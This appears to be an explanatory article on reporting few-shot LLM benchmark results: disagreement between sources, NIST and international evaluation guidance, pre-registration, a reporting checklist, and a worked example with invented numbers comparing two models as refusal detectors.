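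Readers can't check most scores against a second source, because only one party reported results for 98.2% of the pairs. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. That cut-off ignores chance variation, so some of these differences may be noise, but others are too large for that. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, "Llama 3.2" scored 20.9% in one source and 61.8% in another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so those two scores may come from different models.

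### What official guidance asks for

The US guidance on this kind of test is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST released an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A final version doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released in November, covers a different kind of evaluation.

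Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several of the draft's recommendations. In discussing prompt sensitivity, NIST warns that an analysis may not account for the prompt's format, even though changing the format can shift the results. NIST also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. The quoted passages concern prompts in general and don't mention label ratio or the choice of examples.

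The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further. They had tested 14 frontier models as agents, running each task five times, and they argued that repeated runs should be required rather than optional. For a few-shot test, repeating one prompt five times would measure only the randomness in the model's answers. Measuring the effect of the examples requires changing them between runs. The researchers also recommend rewording the prompt, which is closer to changing the examples.

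The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, gives more detailed advice in *Best Practice* (July 2026). This is the group's first such guidance, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators keep full logs of what the model received and wrote, along with the model version, provider, prompt template and scoring method. Whenever they revise a prompt, they should note what they changed, why, and how the results changed.

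The Network also calls for three separate sets of items: two to five for exploring, 70% to 80% of the data for tuning the prompt, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The Network describes tuning and testing on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. The proportions are only a starting point, and they suit heavy tuning better than a simple yes-or-no test. With 1,000 labelled replies, they would leave 200 to 300 for the final score, giving it a standard error of 2.3 to 2.8 points from the items alone. An evaluator who fixes the prompt in advance and draws the examples at random has little to tune and can keep most of the replies for the test.

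The Network's guidance doesn't cover label ratio or the choice of few-shot examples. An evaluator could follow it closely, log a template with three yes examples and one no example, and never learn that the ratio had changed the score. The guidance also doesn't cover tests of whether models refuse requests. But the refusal classifier is an LLM judge, and the Network asks evaluators to check judges against human verdicts on a representative sample.

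### Writing the plan down first

Documentation shows what an evaluator did for the published result, but not what else they tried. If they tested 20 example sets and reported only the best one, they could describe that set completely and the score would still be too high. Pre-registration addresses this by having the evaluator write down the plan before collecting data and store it somewhere that records the date. Medicine and psychology adopted the practice because researchers tended to report the analyses that worked and omit the rest.

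*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) adapts preregistration to AI evaluation in six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase and files the final report beside it at the end of the sixth. The evaluator may change the plan after registering it. For example, if a pilot run shows that a tenth of the answers are unreadable, the evaluator can rewrite the instruction, as long as the final report explains the change.

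The plan for a few-shot test has to be specific, because "four examples per prompt" would still let the evaluator pick whichever four did best. A useful plan includes the pool of labelled items, the label ratio, the orders, the number of draws and the random seed, a number that makes the draws repeatable. It also fixes the threshold, the main measure and the treatment of unreadable answers. The Network describes a stricter form, in which evaluators also draft and approve the report of the results before they start work on the model. If that draft contains an empty results table with a column for false positives, it would be hard to drop the table later without someone noticing.

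Pre-registration can't stop someone from running the test first and registering the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues think that public plans discourage this, because reviewers may ask for changes that researchers can't make once a study is finished. Their evidence that registration reduces false positives comes from other sciences. They illustrate their protocol only with five existing AI evaluations rewritten in its format and one hypothetical evaluation, so its effect on AI benchmarks is untested. Pre-registration also seems to be very rare, since the field for a link to one was empty for every benchmark in the *Evaluation Cards* database.

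### A list for yes-or-no tests

Most of these entries can be stated in a sentence or two. The entries on label ratio, base rate and error rates go beyond the official guidance, and they matter most when a question has only two possible answers.

1. The full prompt and the exact model version. "Four-shot" describes thousands of different prompts. The published text should include the system prompt, the definition of a yes, the answer words and the chat formatting.
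2. How the evaluator chose the examples, and from what data. A random draw gives an ordinary prompt, while a search gives a tuned one. The source of the examples also shows whether copies of test items could have got into the prompt.
3. The label ratio and the order. Either can shift the model toward one answer without improving its judgement.
4. The number of draws, with the score for each. A single score gives no idea of the spread. The number should include any sets that the evaluator tried and dropped.
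5. The zero-shot score, with its error rates. Readers need both to see what the examples added.
6. The base rate. Without it, nobody can tell whether the model beat a program that always says yes.
7. The true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. With both, readers can work out the accuracy at their own base rate, as well as d′ and c.
8. How the script read the answers. This covers the tokens or words it looked for, the temperature, the length limit, and the share of unreadable answers and how they counted. The score can depend on any of these.
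9. Any correction for bias, with the data behind it and the results before and after. A user of the plain prompt won't get the corrected score.

If an LLM judge scored the answers, the report should also include the judge's prompt, examples and error rates. For any confidence interval, the report should state whether it includes the variation between example sets.

Publishing the model's answer to every item, with its probability where available, lets other people try different thresholds. The evaluator can still keep the text of the items private, so that developers can't train on it, and publish an identification number, the correct answer and the model's answer for each one.

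### One result, reported twice

Suppose a company wants to detect refusals in its chatbot's replies and is choosing between two models. All the numbers in this example are invented. The short report reads:

```
We tested both models on 1,000 replies with a four-shot prompt.
Model A detects refusals with 86% accuracy, model B with 81%.
Without examples, model A scores 80%.
```

The company would conclude that model A is better and that the examples improve it by six points. It wouldn't know that 800 of the 1,000 replies and three of the four examples are refusals. With those examples in the prompt, model A wrongly flagged 41% of the replies that weren't refusals.

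The evaluator then repeats the test with balanced examples and reports it in full:

```
Question: Does this reply refuse the user's request? Yes or No.
    Appendix: full prompt, definition of a refusal, model versions.
Test items: 1,000 replies, of which 800 are refusals.
Examples: 2 refusals and 2 other replies in each set. Random draws
    from 200 labelled replies that are not in the test.
Draws: 10 sets, chosen before testing, the same for both models.
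Order: Yes-No-No-Yes in five sets, No-Yes-Yes-No in the other five.
Reading: probabilities of Yes and No as the first token, adding up
    all spellings. Threshold 0.50. The two words together had at
    least 95% of the probability on every item.
Correction: none.
```

| | Model A, zero-shot | Model A, ten sets | Model B, zero-shot | Model B, ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 80% | 87% | 62% | 76% |
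| False-positive rate | 20% | 30% | 8% | 10% |
| Accuracy (80% refusals) | 80.0% | 83.6% | 68.0% | 78.8% |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | – | 79% and 88% | – | 75% and 82% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.0% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 83.0% |
| d′ | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| c | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Model A's accuracy is still about five points higher, but model B is better at telling refusals from other replies. Model B's balanced accuracy is 4.5 points higher, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 8 points that accounts for the choice of sets and items. Model A scores well because it tends to answer yes, and most of the correct answers are yes.

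The company can now estimate how each model would perform on its own replies. At these error rates, model A is more accurate only if more than about 65% of the replies are refusals. If the real share is 5%, then 1,000 replies contain 50 refusals. Model A would correctly flag about 44 of them and wrongly flag 285 other replies, while model B would correctly flag 38 and wrongly flag 95. Even at 80% refusals, model B would be more accurate if the company tuned both thresholds, at about 89% against 86% for model A, assuming bell curves of equal width.

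The few-shot examples raised model A's accuracy by 3.6 points, but its d′ stayed at 1.7 and its balanced accuracy fell slightly, so the examples mostly made it more likely to say yes. Model B's d′ rose from 1.7 to 2.0, which suggests that the examples helped it distinguish refusals from other responses.

Using ten sets of examples instead of one hardly changed the gap in accuracy between the models. The company's decision changed because of the base rate and the error rates, which the evaluator could have calculated from the answers to the original prompt without running the models again.

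### What the extra runs cost

The full report took 22,000 model calls: ten few-shot runs and one zero-shot run on 1,000 replies, for each of two models. If a few-shot prompt has 550 tokens and a zero-shot prompt has 150, the input totals about 11 million tokens and costs about $34 at an assumed price of $3 per million. If the models also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, that would add about $330 at $15 per million output tokens. The same design could cost thousands of dollars on tests with long documents or many models.

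The Network leaves open what evaluators with little money should prioritize. For a yes-or-no test, a reasonable minimum is 250 labelled items, half of them yes items, run once zero-shot and once with each of five random sets of two yes and two no examples. The sets should alternate between the two orders in the report above. That makes 1,500 calls per model, which would cost about $2 at the same prices, or $25 with reasoning. The labels will probably cost more, since two people spending a minute each on every reply would need over eight hours in total.

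If the scores average 80% and vary by 3 points between example sets, this design has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Using all 1,500 calls on a single set would give a standard error of 3.2 points, require six times as many labelled items and not measure the spread between sets. Neither design can distinguish two models that are a couple of points apart, but the one with fewer items would detect a lean as large as model A's.

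Evaluators who can run a benchmark only twice should use two different example sets, one ending in a yes and the other in a no, and publish both scores with their error rates. If the two false-positive rates are far apart, readers will know not to rely on either score, though they won't be able to tell whether the order or the examples made the difference.
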